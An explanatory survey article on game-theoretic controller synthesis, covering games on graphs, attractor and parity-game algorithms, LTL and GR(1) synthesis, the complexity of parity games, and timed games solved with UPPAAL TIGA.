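# Game-theoretic controller synthesis: from winning strategies for one controller to equilibria among several agents

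## Controllers, agents and games on graphs

Controller synthesis is the automatic construction of a control program. An engineer supplies a model of the system to control and a specification, a precise statement of how the system must behave. An algorithm then returns a program that meets the specification, or reports that no such program exists. The algorithm usually relies on game theory, treating the controller as a player in a game and computing how that player should move. For decades the game had two sides with opposed goals. More recently, researchers have turned to systems of many agents with their own goals. For these systems they compute equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy.

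### From a specification to a game

Controllers are programs that run reactive systems, computer systems that interact with their surroundings without a natural end. *Non-Zero Sum Game Graphs*, a project page of the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB), gives engine control units, autopilots and medical devices as examples. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* contrasts them with programs that read an input, compute a result and stop. A reactive system must act before it has seen all its input. Whatever the controller cannot decide is part of its environment. In an example from Bruyère's *Computer aided synthesis* (2017), an autopilot sets the speed of the plane but cannot control the weather.

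Such a system produces no final result to check, so its specification has to apply to whole runs. Formally, the specification is a set of infinite sequences of inputs and outputs, and the controller is correct if every run it can produce is in the set. Finkbeiner's example is an arbiter, a circuit that gives two clients access to a shared resource such as a communication bus. A client sends a request and waits for a grant. The specification requires that the arbiter never grant access to both clients at once and that it eventually grant every request. Finkbeiner points out that a circuit can satisfy this specification by ignoring the requests and alternating grants between the clients. An engineer who wants grants only after requests has to add that to the specification.

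*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) uses a simplified hydroelectric dam to show how controlling a system can be treated as a game. The states of the system are water levels and pending decisions, and a token marks the current state. In some states the control program picks the next step, such as whether to release water when the level is high. In others the next step depends on rain, drought, or a request for power from the grid operator. The specification is that the token never reaches the state Flood. If the program holds water back when the level is high, a drought or a request for power may prevent a flood, but if rain comes first, the dam floods and the program can't stop it. The program therefore has to release water whenever the level is high.

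Brice assigns the events to an antagonist, a second player whose goal is to breach the specification. Rain has no goals, but treating it as an opponent is useful because a strategy that defeats the worst sequence of events also copes with every milder one. The controller is then one player, the environment is the other, and the specification is the controller's objective. A correct controller is a winning strategy, one that meets the objective against every possible behaviour of the opponent. Brice recommends this approach for systems where errors have severe consequences, arguing that machine learning works from a partial record of the world and can give at best statistical satisfaction. However, a winning strategy is guaranteed to work only for the events in the model, so an event that the modeller left out could still cause a flood.

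### Early history

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed the founding problem, which asks for a method that takes a requirement in a logical language and either finds a circuit that satisfies it for every input sequence or determines that none exists. Büchi and Landweber (1967), in *Solving Sequential Conditions by Finite State Strategies*, solved it for a broad logic of sequences, and Büchi and Landweber (1969), in *Solving sequential conditions by finite-state strategies*, published the result in a journal. They credited Robert McNaughton with the link to games. At each time step one player chooses an input and the other answers with an output, and the second player wins if the two infinite sequences together satisfy the requirement. Büchi and Landweber proved that in every such game one of the two players has a winning strategy, and that a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many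 internal states, can carry it out. Their algorithm was far too slow for practical use, because no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time needed to translate the logic into automata. In the 1980s Amir Pnueli's introduction of temporal logic, a more economical language for statements such as "every request is eventually granted", revived interest in the problem, and by 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner were synthesising programs from it. They also found that when a program consists of several processes that see different inputs, no algorithm can decide in general whether a solution exists, even for two independent processes. Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham came to a similar problem from control theory in the same decade. In their version, as Walukiewicz presents it in *A landscape with games in the background*, a finite automaton called the plant describes everything the uncontrolled system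 could do, and its events are either controllable or uncontrollable. A controller may forbid only controllable events, and it must keep every remaining behaviour within an admissible set. Ramadge and Wonham looked mainly for the controller that forbids as little as possible, because a controller that forbids everything is useless even though it is often safe.

Games on graphs thus entered computer science through logic and automata theory, and researchers in program verification and synthesis took them up later (Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues, *Games on Graphs*, 2023). Practical tools took longer still. Finkbeiner dates the first competition between synthesis tools, which had roughly 500 benchmark problems, to 2014. Finkbeiner also counts an arbiter for AMBA AHB, an industrial standard for on-chip communication, among the first real designs that the algorithms could handle.

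### Plays, strategies and payoffs

The dam game has most of the elements of a general definition. Bruyère starts from an arena, which consists of a finite set of players, a finite set *V* of vertices and a set *E* of directed edges between them. The vertices are the states of the system, and the edges are its possible steps. Each vertex belongs to exactly one player and has at least one outgoing edge. The players share a single token. The owner of the vertex under the token chooses an outgoing edge, and the token moves along it.

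A play, written ρ = ρ₀ρ₁ρ₂…, is the infinite path that the token follows, and it represents one complete run of the system. A history is a finite path that records a play so far. Brice uses infinite plays, even though no dam operates for ever, because it is hard to put an upper bound on the number of power requests a dam will receive, and a specification such as "meet every request" should hold for all of them.

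A game with two steps is enough to illustrate the remaining terms. Player 1 moves first and chooses Stop or Go. Stop ends the game with payoff 0 for each player. After Go, player 2 chooses Help, which gives each player 1, or Refuse, which gives each player 0. In pairs, with player 1's payoff first:

| Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Stop | (0, 0) |
| Go, then Help | (1, 1) |
| Go, then Refuse | (0, 0) |

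The model requires infinite plays, so each of the three end states has an edge back to itself that keeps the token there. The game closely resembles one of Brice's, in which two people decide in turn whether to sign a document, and both earn money only if both sign. A later variant also lets player 2 choose Exploit after Go, a third exit with payoffs (0, 1).

A strategy for player *i* is a function σᵢ that assigns a next vertex to every history ending at a vertex of player *i*. It covers even histories that may never occur, so in the two-step example player 2's strategy specifies Help or Refuse even if player 1 is going to choose Stop. Bruyère calls a strategy positional if it depends only on the current vertex. Other strategies need memory. For example, to turn left on the first visit to a vertex and right on every later visit, a player must remember whether the token has been there before.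 If a finite amount of such information suffices, the strategy has finite memory and a finite-state machine can carry it out, which matters for synthesis because the strategy has to be implemented as a controller.

A strategy profile contains one strategy for each player. If nothing happens by chance, a profile and a starting vertex determine a single play, called the outcome of the profile. Each player in the two-step example has two strategies, so there are four profiles, but they have only three outcomes because "Stop, with Help planned" and "Stop, with Refuse planned" produce the same play.

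What a player wants from a play can take two forms. An objective Ωᵢ is a set of plays, and player *i* succeeds if the outcome belongs to it. Three kinds recur throughout the literature:

- A reachability objective contains the plays that visit some target set of vertices at least once.
- A safety objective contains the plays that never visit a given set. Keeping the dam away from Flood is of this kind.
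- A Büchi objective contains the plays that visit a given set infinitely often, which suits requirements such as returning to a ready state again and again.

The other form is a payoff function *f*ᵢ, which assigns a number to every play. It can express matters of degree that an objective cannot, such as how much energy a run consumes. Typically the modeller puts a weight on each edge and combines the weights along the play, for example by taking their long-run average, or by multiplying the weight of step *n* by λⁿ for some λ between 0 and 1 and adding up the results, so that later steps count for less. If the number measures something undesirable, such as energy use, the player tries to make it small. An objective is the special case in which the payoff is 1 for plays in Ωᵢ and 0 for all others. The two-step example uses objectives, and for both players Ωᵢ contains only the play that goes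 through Help. Once Exploit is available, player 2's objective contains two plays and player 1's still contains one.

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so if player 1 wants a play in Ω, player 2 wants a play outside Ω. The game between the dam and its antagonist is zero-sum. The two-step example is non-zero-sum because Help is good for both players. In a non-zero-sum game, the players' interests need not be exact opposites, but they can still conflict. The example with Exploit contains both a common interest and a possible conflict.

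All the games so far are turn-based, meaning that one player moves in each state. In a concurrent game, several players choose at once, and their combined choices determine the next state. The prisoner's dilemma is a concurrent game with a single round, in which two prisoners each confess or deny without seeing the other's choice. In Brice's version, both serve 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both deny. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves 10 years. The payoffs are costs, and their total varies between 2 and 10 years, so the game is also non-zero-sum. Bruyère and Brice keep to turn-based games, which are easier to analyse. However, components of a real system often act at the same time, and modelling their moves in sequence lets the later mover see the earlier choice.

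The strategies defined above are pure, meaning that the history determines the next move. A mixed strategy instead assigns probabilities to the available moves. If Player 2 tosses a fair coin to choose between Help and Refuse, each player's expected payoff after Go is ½. The game itself may also include chance, for example if the model gives rain a probability instead of letting an antagonist control it. In either case, a profile determines a probability distribution over plays, and the usual practice is to compare expected payoffs.

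### Many agents with separate goals

Brice then extends the dam example to the surrounding electricity grid. A grid operator has to keep production and consumption in balance at every moment. Consumers dislike outages, and private dam companies lose money if they get too few chances to sell. A company might therefore run its dam without a request, at a competitor's expense. The companies can't be expected to put the grid's stability before their own income, though they aren't trying to harm the grid.

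Computer scientists class distributed energy systems of this sort as collective adaptive systems. *Rigorous engineering of collective adaptive systems* (De Nicola, Jähnichen and Wirsing, 2020) defines such a system as a collection of collaborating entities that adapt at runtime to changing surroundings and new requirements. The entities often have their own objectives, and their interactions can have unexpected effects. Other examples are robot swarms, sensor networks and smart traffic. The European Commission did much to establish the term by organising a workshop on the fundamentals of these systems in 2009 and then funding research on them.

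The European project CASSTING (Collective Adaptive System Synthesis with Non-zero-sum Games) aimed to bring controller synthesis to this setting. It ran from 1 April 2013 to 30 April 2016, led by the CNRS, the French national research centre. According to its entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it cost €2,737,964, of which the EU contributed €2,007,358.

The project's description on CORDIS uses the vocabulary of games on graphs, in which components are players, their behaviour is a strategy, runs of the system are plays, and specifications are winning conditions. The new part was to replace two opposed players with many players that have separate goals, and to supply algorithms and tools for the resulting non-zero-sum games. The description also takes a wider view of collective adaptive systems than De Nicola and colleagues do, since components may work together or as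 adversaries and may appear or disappear while the system runs. This wider view is natural for a game theorist, because if all the components shared a single goal, one could compute a joint plan for the whole team and would have little use for separate objectives.

In *Multi-player quantitative games*, a report from the project's first year, Brihaye, Geeraerts and Srba (2014) give two reasons why the older models fall short. First, the behaviour of these systems depends on quantities, above all time and energy, so a yes-or-no verdict on a run is too coarse. Second, the agents do not always compete strictly against each other; each tries to do well for itself. "Winner" and "loser" then no longer have an obvious meaning, so Brihaye and colleagues propose to look for equilibria instead. The shift was gradual, and only one of the seven finished contributions in their report concerns equilibria.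 The others deal with two-player energy games or with quantitative verification, which the report presents partly as preparation for results on games.

De Nicola and colleagues consider collective adaptive systems typically too complex to generate automatically as a whole, although algorithms can produce some crucial parts. In April 2016, CORDIS's *How game theory can lead to energy efficient solutions* reported two case studies that fit this assessment. One produced a controller for the floor heating of a house, and the other looked for good ways to consume and trade energy in a block of houses with solar panels.

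## Winning strategies and how they are computed

In a game between a controller and its environment, the controller has a winning strategy if there is a strategy σ such that, for every strategy τ of the environment, the outcome of σ and τ is in the controller's objective Ω. Because of the order of the quantifiers, an engineer designing an autopilot must fix a single program that copes with all weather. If the quantifiers were swapped, so that each τ only needed some σ that beats it, the controller could choose its strategy after learning everything the environment would do, and an autopilot that relied on a perfect weather forecast could pass the test.

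A player's winning region is the set of vertices from which that player has a winning strategy. In the two-step example, player 1 wants the play to go through Help, but the starting vertex is outside player 1's winning region because player 2 can answer Go with Refuse. Solving a game means computing the winning regions and strategies that win from them.

### Determinacy

A zero-sum game is determined if, from every vertex, one of the two players has a winning strategy. Some games are not determined. For example, if two players show heads or tails at the same moment and the first player wins when the coins match, neither player has a pure strategy that always wins. However, Donald Martin proved in 1975 that turn-based games with Borel objectives are determined. A set of plays is Borel if it can be built from conditions on a finite beginning of the play by repeatedly taking complements and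 countable unions. Every objective in this section is Borel.

Determinacy helps an engineer when synthesis fails. If no controller can meet the specification, the environment has a winning strategy, which an algorithm can return as an explanation. By playing against it, the engineer can find out which events break the specification, then weaken the requirement or add a realistic assumption about the environment. But as Bruyère points out, Martin's theorem does not show which player wins or what the winning strategy looks like. The strategy might need unlimited memory, which no real controller has. Finding the winner and the form of the strategy requires an algorithm for the particular kind of objective.

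### Reachability and safety

For a reachability objective, the algorithm works backwards from the target. It computes the target's attractor, the set of all vertices from which the controller can force the token into the target. Let A₀ be the target set. Each round extends Aₖ to Aₖ₊₁ by adding

- every controller vertex with at least one edge into Aₖ, because the controller can take that edge, and
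- every environment vertex whose edges all lead into Aₖ, because the environment has no other way to go.

The computation stops when a round adds nothing. In the following graph of six vertices, the controller wants to reach t.

| Vertex | Who moves | Edges lead to | Added in round |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | controller | t | 0 (target) |
| a | controller | t, e | 1 |
| b | environment | t, a | 2 |
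| c | controller | b, d | 3 |
| d | environment | a, e | never |
| e | controller | d | never |

The computation starts with A₀ = {t}. Round 1 adds a, because the controller moves there and can take the edge to t instead of the one to e. Vertex b also has an edge to t, but the environment moves there and could go to a, which isn't in A₀. Once a is in the set, both edges of b lead into it, so round 2 adds b. Round 3 adds c because of its edge to b. Round 4 adds nothing, because the environment can move from d to e, and the only edge from e leads back to d, so d can't join until e does and e can't join until d does. The attractor is therefore {t, a, b, c}.

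At each controller vertex in the set, the controller takes the edge that brought the vertex into the set, so it moves from c to b and from a to t. Every move, including any the environment makes at b, leads to a vertex from an earlier round, so the token reaches t in at most three steps. From d and e, the environment wins by always moving from d to e. Both strategies are positional. A program that counts how many edges of each environment vertex still lead outside the set needs to process each edge only once, so its running time is linear in the size of the graph.

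Safety is the same problem with the players' roles exchanged. In the dam game, the controller must avoid Flood, so the antagonist has a reachability objective. The algorithm computes the antagonist's attractor of Flood, and everything outside it is the controller's winning region. The attractor contains the state in which the program has held water back at a high level, but not the state before it, where the program can still release water. The controller may take any edge that does not enter the attractor, and allowing all of these edges gives the least restrictive controller, the kind Ramadge and Wonham were looking for. A version of this computation on sets of clock values solves timed games, in which the players also choose when to move.

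### Büchi and parity objectives

A Büchi objective requires the token to visit the target infinitely often, so it matters where the token can go after the first visit. Suppose we replace the loop at t in the graph above with an edge to c. Starting from t, a, b or c, the controller can then visit t infinitely often. If the edge leads to d instead, the controller can still reach t from a, b and c, but only once, because the environment then keeps the token moving between d and e.

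An algorithm can detect this by computing attractors repeatedly. It first computes the controller's attractor of the target. From any vertex outside that set, the environment can prevent even a single visit, so the controller loses there. The controller also loses wherever the environment can force the token to such a vertex. The algorithm deletes these vertices and repeats on the smaller graph. In the version where t leads to d, the vertices outside the attractor are d and e. The environment's attractor of {d, e} adds t first, then a and b, and finally c, so the controller wins nowhere. If a pass deletes nothing, the controller wins from all the remaining vertices by heading for the target, taking any remaining edge out of it, and heading for it again. This strategy is also positional.

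Parity objectives generalise Büchi objectives. Each vertex has a natural number, its priority, and the controller wins a play if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. (Some papers use the lowest.) A Büchi objective gives priority 2 to target vertices and 1 to all others. With more priorities, a modeller can rank good and bad events. If waiting has priority 1, serving a client 2 and breaking down 3, the controller wins if it serves clients infinitely often and breaks down only finitely often.

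The classic way to solve parity games is a recursive algorithm that goes back to Robert McNaughton and Wiesław Zielonka. Suppose the highest priority in the game is even. The algorithm computes the controller's attractor A of the vertices with that priority, then solves the smaller game on the remaining vertices. If the environment wins nowhere in the smaller game, the controller wins everywhere in the original one. A play then either enters A infinitely often, which lets the controller force the highest priority infinitely often, or eventually stays outside A, where the controller has a winning strategy. If the environment wins some region of the smaller game, it also wins that region in the original game, because the controller has no edge from there into A. The algorithm then removes the environment's attractor of that region and solves what is left. When the highest priority is odd, the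 players swap roles. Each call can make two more calls on games that are only slightly smaller, so the running time is exponential in the worst case.

Parity games are positionally determined, meaning that each player has a positional strategy that wins from every vertex in that player's winning region. Combinations of simpler objectives can require memory. Suppose an arbiter chooses at a single vertex between edges to Grant 1 and Grant 2, both of which lead back to that vertex, and must visit both grants infinitely often. A positional strategy always makes the same choice and starves one client, but one bit of memory is enough to alternate. For an objective of visiting each of *k* target sets infinitely often, *k* memory states suffice. The memory can also be built into the graph by copying each vertex once per memory state, so that a positional strategy wins on the larger graph. Parity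 games are important largely because this works for every specification that a finite automaton can express.

### From temporal logic to a controller

Engineers usually state requirements in a logic such as Pnueli's linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, including G for "always" and F for "eventually". If r₁ and r₂ stand for requests and g₁ and g₂ for grants, the arbiter's specification is G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂), G(r₁ → F g₁) and G(r₂ → F g₂).

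The first step translates the specification into an automaton that reads a run and accepts it if the run satisfies the formula. The automaton's states track which parts of the formula still have to come true, so there can be exponentially many states. The automaton is generally nondeterministic. For example, for the formula FG p ("from some point on, p always holds"), it guesses when that point has arrived.

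A game cannot use such guesses, because whether a guess is right may depend on inputs the environment has not yet chosen. The second step therefore converts the automaton into a deterministic one with a parity condition. The new automaton must track every guess the old one could have made, which can cause another exponential increase in size. For the formula G(r₁ → F g₁), the result has only two states, "no request pending" and "request pending", and it accepts a run if the run visits the first state infinitely often.

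In the third step, the states of the deterministic automaton become the vertices of a game. In each round, the environment chooses the requests, the controller chooses the grants, and the automaton moves to its next state. The controller wins if the automaton accepts. A positional winning strategy in this game is a finite-state controller whose memory is the automaton's state.

Two exponential steps in a row make the worst case doubly exponential. Ignoring constant factors, a formula of length 5 gives 2⁵ = 32 states after the first step and 2³², about 4.3 billion, after the second. For length 10, the second number has more than 300 digits. No algorithm can avoid this growth in general, because LTL synthesis is complete for the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. A particular specification may still be solvable in practice, because many formulas that engineers write produce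 far smaller automata, and a tool can limit the search to controllers below a given size.

Another option is to restrict the specification. In 2006 Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar proposed a fragment called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. Apart from conditions on the initial state and on single steps, a GR(1) specification has the form

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ),

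where GF means "infinitely often". Each pᵢ is an assumption about the environment, and each qⱼ is a guarantee that the controller must give if the assumptions hold. Since these conditions refer only to current states, an algorithm can work directly on the graph of the system's states, using nested computations similar to the one for Büchi objectives, and needs no general translation into automata. Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar showed that the time grows with the cube of the number of states. That number is itself exponential in the number of signals, since 20 on-off signals already have about a million combinations, but one exponential has disappeared.

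GR(1) can also handle some requirements that do not directly fit its form. For "every request is eventually granted", an engineer can add the two-state automaton from above to the system and require it to be in the state "no request pending" infinitely often. In 2007 Roderick Bloem and colleagues used GR(1) to synthesise the arbiter for the AMBA AHB bus, assuming that the bus becomes ready infinitely often. One weakness of GR(1) is that a controller can satisfy the specification by preventing an assumption from holding, because an implication is true whenever its left side is false. For example, if a robot's specification assumes that a door opens infinitely often, the robot could meet the specification by blocking the door.

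### The value of a quantitative game

When plays have payoffs, "winning" needs a threshold. Bruyère formulates the threshold problem as whether player 1 has a strategy that secures at least a given payoff μ against every strategy of the opponent. The highest payoff that player 1 can secure is the value of the game. In symbols, if σ ranges over the strategies of the player who maximises and τ over those of the player who minimises, the value is

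max over σ of (min over τ of the payoff of the outcome).

If the game is determined, moving the minimum over τ outside the maximum gives the same value. The maximiser can guarantee this value, and the minimiser can prevent anything higher.

An example adapted from Bruyère, with numbers added for the payoffs, has two vertices where a player must choose. At the first, player 1 either leaves the game with payoff 2 or passes the token to player 2, who either ends the game with payoff 3 or passes the token back. If they pass it back and forth forever, the payoff is 1. Player 1 can secure 2 by leaving at once, and player 2 can keep the payoff to at most 2 by always passing the token back, so the value is 2. In a game with several players, one can define a value for each player by treating all the others as a single opponent.

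In a mean-payoff game, the payoff is the long-run average of the weights on the edges. If only one player has choices, the best plan is to reach the cycle with the best average weight and stay on it. With two players the game is harder to solve, but each player still has an optimal positional strategy, as Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski proved in the 1970s.

This result depends closely on how the payoff is defined. Żyndul (2026) studies games that stop as soon as the token returns to a vertex it has already visited. If the payoff is the average over the loop just closed, the game is equivalent to the ordinary mean-payoff game. If the path leading to the loop also counts, positional strategies no longer suffice, and deciding whether the value is at least 0 becomes PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. In Żyndul's proof, the players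 first move the token through vertices that assign true or false to the variables of a logical formula. The opponent then picks a clause, and the maximiser must immediately return to a visited vertex, which is possible only if the assignment makes that clause true. To play well, the maximiser has to remember the assignment, and the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

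If the game includes chance, the value can be a probability of winning. *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn and Hasuo, 2026) describes value iteration, a numerical counterpart of the attractor for reachability. It assigns 1 to target states and 0 to all others, then repeatedly updates each state's number from those of its successors, so that the numbers rise towards the true probabilities. For safety, states outside the forbidden set start at 1 and the numbers fall. For parity objectives, updates that consider only neighbouring states may approach the wrong numbers, whether the numbers rise or fall. The paper's algorithm corrects these updates using information about the regions in which one player wins with probability 1.

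### How hard are parity games?

The question of whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time goes back at least to 1991, when Allen Emerson and Charanjit Jutla asked it. By 1993 researchers knew that the problem lies in NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems for which both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. For parity games, the proof is a positional strategy for the winner. Once that strategy is fixed, only the loser has choices left, and a computer can quickly check whether the loser can form a favourable cycle. Membership in both classes suggested that a polynomial-time algorithm might exist.

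Strategy improvement algorithms were one group of candidates. They start with any strategy for one player, compute the opponent's best reply, change the strategy wherever that helps, and repeat. They work well in practice, but Oliver Friedmann constructed games on which the standard versions take exponentially many rounds. Researchers then adapted these games to linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Non-Zero-Sum-Games and Control* (2015), a report on a research seminar, this gave new lower bounds for algorithms that solve linear programs.

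In 2017 Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain, Bakhadyr Khoussainov, Wei Li and Frank Stephan found an algorithm that solves parity games in quasi-polynomial time. For a game with *n* vertices and *d* priorities, the time is at most about *n* raised to the power log *d* + 6, so the exponent grows very slowly with the number of priorities. The algorithm keeps a short record of favourable stretches of the play so far, with just enough detail to recognise a winner. Adding this record to the vertices turns the parity game into a reachability game, which an attractor computation can solve. Several different quasi-polynomial algorithms followed, so the bound is well established.

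A polynomial algorithm would be a further step. *Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, 2025) presents one that takes time proportional to *n*²(*n* + *m*), where *m* is the number of edges. This algorithm removes a region only once its winner is certain, whereas earlier attractor-based algorithms set regions aside before determining who wins there, as the recursive algorithm does with A. The proof depends on the claim that a new kind of attractor always finds a smallest dominion, a region in which one player can win without leaving it. If this claim fails for even one game, the time bound no longer follows. The result rests on a single preprint, unlike the quasi-polynomial bound, so it is weak evidence that this old question is settled.

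Later papers still place related problems in NP ∩ coNP. Żyndul does so for the threshold problem for mean-payoff games, and Phalakarn and Hasuo do so for stochastic parity games. Both classifications are consistent with a polynomial algorithm, since every problem that has one belongs to both classes. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (2026) lowers a time bound, but the new bound still grows faster than any polynomial.

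Winning strategies can also be computed by linear programming. *From Parity and Payoff Games to Linear Programming* (Schewe, 2009) begins with a known translation of parity games into mean-payoff games. In a game with *n* vertices, a priority *c* becomes the weight (−*n*)ᶜ, so with 10 vertices the priorities 0 to 4 become 1, −10, 100, −1,000 and 10,000. A cycle that repeats no vertex has at most *n* edges, so the highest priority on it outweighs all the lower ones together, and the sign of the cycle's total weight shows which player wins.

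The next step is to describe the mean-payoff game by inequalities. A linear program can easily express a minimum, because a value is at most the minimum of several terms exactly when it is at most each of them. The maximiser's choices require a maximum, which cannot be split up in this way. Schewe replaces the maximum of the terms t₁, …, tₖ with the logarithm, to a large base *b*, of the sum of the powers bᵗ¹, …, bᵗᵏ. The result slightly exceeds the maximum, but if *b* is large enough, the errors around a cycle add up to less than 1. Since the weights are whole numbers, such errors can't turn a negative total into a non-negative one. Taking the powers of *b* as variables then makes all the inequalities linear.

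Schewe's translation produces very large coefficients. With 10 vertices and two edges from each, *b* has to exceed 2¹⁰, and the weight 10,000 leads to a coefficient of more than 30,000 digits. The translation is therefore efficient only in the unit-cost model, which counts every arithmetic operation as one step however long the numbers are. The linear programming algorithms known in 2009 were of little help, since the number of operations they perform grows with the number of digits.

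Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* reports that OpenAI removed that obstacle in November 2026 by resolving the question of a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, one whose number of operations depends only on the number of variables and inequalities. Such an algorithm is also polynomial in the unit-cost model. Schewe had written that a polynomial algorithm for linear programming in that model would make a polynomial algorithm for parity games seem "likely", but did not prove that the first implies the second. An algorithm that uses few operations can still take a long time if each involves numbers with exponentially many digits, so the linear programming result does not, through this translation alone, settle whether parity games have a polynomial algorithm.

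*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also lists a new polynomial-time algorithm for finding the optimal strategy in a stochastic zero-sum game with perfect information. As Phalakarn and Hasuo note, stochastic parity games are equivalent, up to polynomial-time translations, to stochastic games with reachability, mean-payoff or discounted payoffs, and ordinary parity games are the special case without chance moves. The result's implications for parity games therefore depend on which payoffs the algorithm covers.

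A polynomial-time algorithm for parity games would speed up only the last of the three steps in synthesis from LTL. The size of the game solved in that step can already be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

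## Real-time controllers from UPPAAL TIGA

In the games solved so far, the controller chose which edge to take but not when to take it. Many controllers also have to get the timing right. For example, a pump that starts two seconds late may leave a machine short of oil. UPPAAL TIGA, a program developed from work in Aalborg and Nantes, computes winning strategies for games in which both players also choose when to move.

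### Timed automata and timed games

TIGA's models are based on timed automata, whose theory Rajeev Alur and David Dill published in 1994. A timed automaton is a finite graph with a finite set of clocks, which are variables that all increase at the same rate as time passes. The graph's vertices are usually called locations. An edge may have a guard, a condition on the clocks that must hold when the system takes the edge, and may reset some clocks to 0. A location may have an invariant, a condition that must hold while the system stays there.

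Suppose a pump must wait at least two seconds between switches. The model needs a clock z, which every switch resets to 0, and the guard z ≥ 2 on the edges between Off and On. A guard permits a move but does not force it. If a machine must change state after exactly two seconds, the model also needs an invariant such as t ≤ 2 on the machine's clock t, which forces the system to leave the location by then.

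In a timed game, controllable edges belong to the controller and uncontrollable edges belong to the environment, while locations belong to neither. Brihaye and colleagues explain that at every moment, each player can either wait or take one of its own edges whose guard holds. A strategy for the controller therefore assigns to each state (a location together with the clock values) either a controllable edge or the instruction to wait. Waiting can be the best choice because a guard may become true later, or one of the environment's edges may become unavailable.

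The environment has priority if both players want to act at the same moment, according to *UPPAAL-Tiga* (Behrmann, Cougnard and colleagues, 2007). But it never has to act, so the controller can't rely on it to make a helpful move.

### A game with one clock

The following game comes from *Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games* (Cassez, David and colleagues, 2005), the paper that introduced TIGA's algorithm. The game has one clock, x, and starts in location 1 with x = 0. The controller wins by reaching Goal.

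| From | To | Who can move | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | controller | x ≤ 1 |
| 1 | 3 | environment | x < 1 (the move resets x to 0) |
| 1 | 5 | environment | x > 1 |
| 2 | Goal | controller | x ≥ 2 |
| 2 | 3 | environment | x < 1 |
| 3 | 4 | controller | none |
| 4 | 2 | controller | x ≤ 1 |

Location 5 has no exit, so the controller must leave location 1 before x exceeds 1. It can win by moving to location 2 at once, waiting there until x = 2 and then moving to Goal. While x is below 1, the environment can move the system from location 2 to location 3. If it does, the controller moves to location 4 at once and waits until x = 1 before returning to location 2. The environment can no longer make that move, so the controller can wait one more time unit and move to Goal.

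The controller has to wait in location 4. If it went back to location 2 while x was still below 1, the environment could divert it again, and this loop could repeat forever without x reaching 1.

### From clock values to zones

A clock has infinitely many possible values, so a program can't list every state of a timed game as a vertex. But guards and invariants compare clocks only with whole numbers. In the example, the same moves are available at x = 0.3 and x = 0.4. TIGA therefore works with zones, which are sets of clock values that satisfy a list of constraints such as x ≤ 3 or x − y < 2. A zone may contain infinitely many values, but the program stores only a table of bounds on the clocks and their differences. Finitely many zones are enough, because once a clock has passed the largest number in the model, its exact value no longer matters.

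A symbolic state is a location together with a zone. The example has six: locations 1 to 4 with x ≥ 0, location 5 with x > 1, and Goal with x ≥ 2. The algorithm has to work out which part of each zone is winning, because treating the six states as vertices of an ordinary game loses the timing information. The environment has an edge from location 1 to location 5, so an attractor computation on the six vertices would classify the initial state as losing for the controller, even though the controller can leave location 1 before that edge opens.

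The older method works backwards from the goal. If X is a set of winning states, the next, larger set is

π(X) = Predₜ(X ∪ cPred(X), uPred(X̄)).

Here cPred(X) contains the states with a controllable edge into X, and uPred(X̄) contains those from which the environment can move into X̄, the set of states outside X. Predₜ(A, B) contains the states from which the system gets into A by letting time pass, without entering B on the way or on arrival. This is the attractor computation with waiting added. It ends after finitely many rounds, but it may spend much of its time on states that the system can never reach from its starting point.

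### The on-the-fly algorithm

Cassez and colleagues avoid this by exploring forwards from the start and sending information about winning states backwards as soon as they find any. They adapted Xinxin Liu and Scott Smolka's method for finite graphs. The algorithm keeps a list of edges to process. For every symbolic state S it has found, it also records Win[S], the part of S shown to be winning so far, and Depend[S], the edges whose starting points it must re-examine if Win[S] grows.

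At each step, the algorithm takes an edge from S to S′ off the list.

- If S′ is new, the algorithm records it and adds its outgoing edges to the list. If S′ contains goal states, the edge from S also goes back on the list, so that S gets a second look.
- If the algorithm already knows S′, it recomputes Win[S] using the formula above and what it knows about the successors of S. If Win[S] has grown, all the edges in Depend[S] go back on the list.

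It stops when Win contains the starting state, which means the controller can win, or when the list is empty, which means it can't. The paper's run on the example begins as follows.

| Step | Action | Winning values found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | explore the edge from 1 to 2 | none |
| 2 | explore the edge from 2 to Goal | all of Goal |
| 3 | re-examine location 2 | x ≥ 1 |
| 4 | re-examine location 1 | x = 1 |
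| 5–6 | explore the edges from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 | none |
| 7 | re-examine location 4 | x ≤ 1 |
| 8 | re-examine location 3 | x ≤ 1 |
| 9 | re-examine location 2 | x ≥ 0 |
| 10 | re-examine location 1 | x ≤ 1 |

In step 3 the algorithm accepts only x ≥ 1 in location 2, because below 1 the environment can move to location 3, which the algorithm has not yet explored. Once it has established that the controller also wins from location 3, it can accept every value of x in location 2. Step 10 adds x = 0 in location 1, the starting state, so the algorithm can stop without exploring location 5. Emptying the list would take three more steps.

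A small change to the model gives the shortest time in which the controller can guarantee a win. The modeller adds a second clock z that no edge resets, requires z ≤ 5 in every location, and leaves the starting value of z open. The algorithm, now run without early stopping, finds that the controller wins if z starts between 0 and 3, inclusive. Starting at 3 leaves two time units before z reaches 5, so two time units is the shortest time within which the controller can guarantee reaching Goal.

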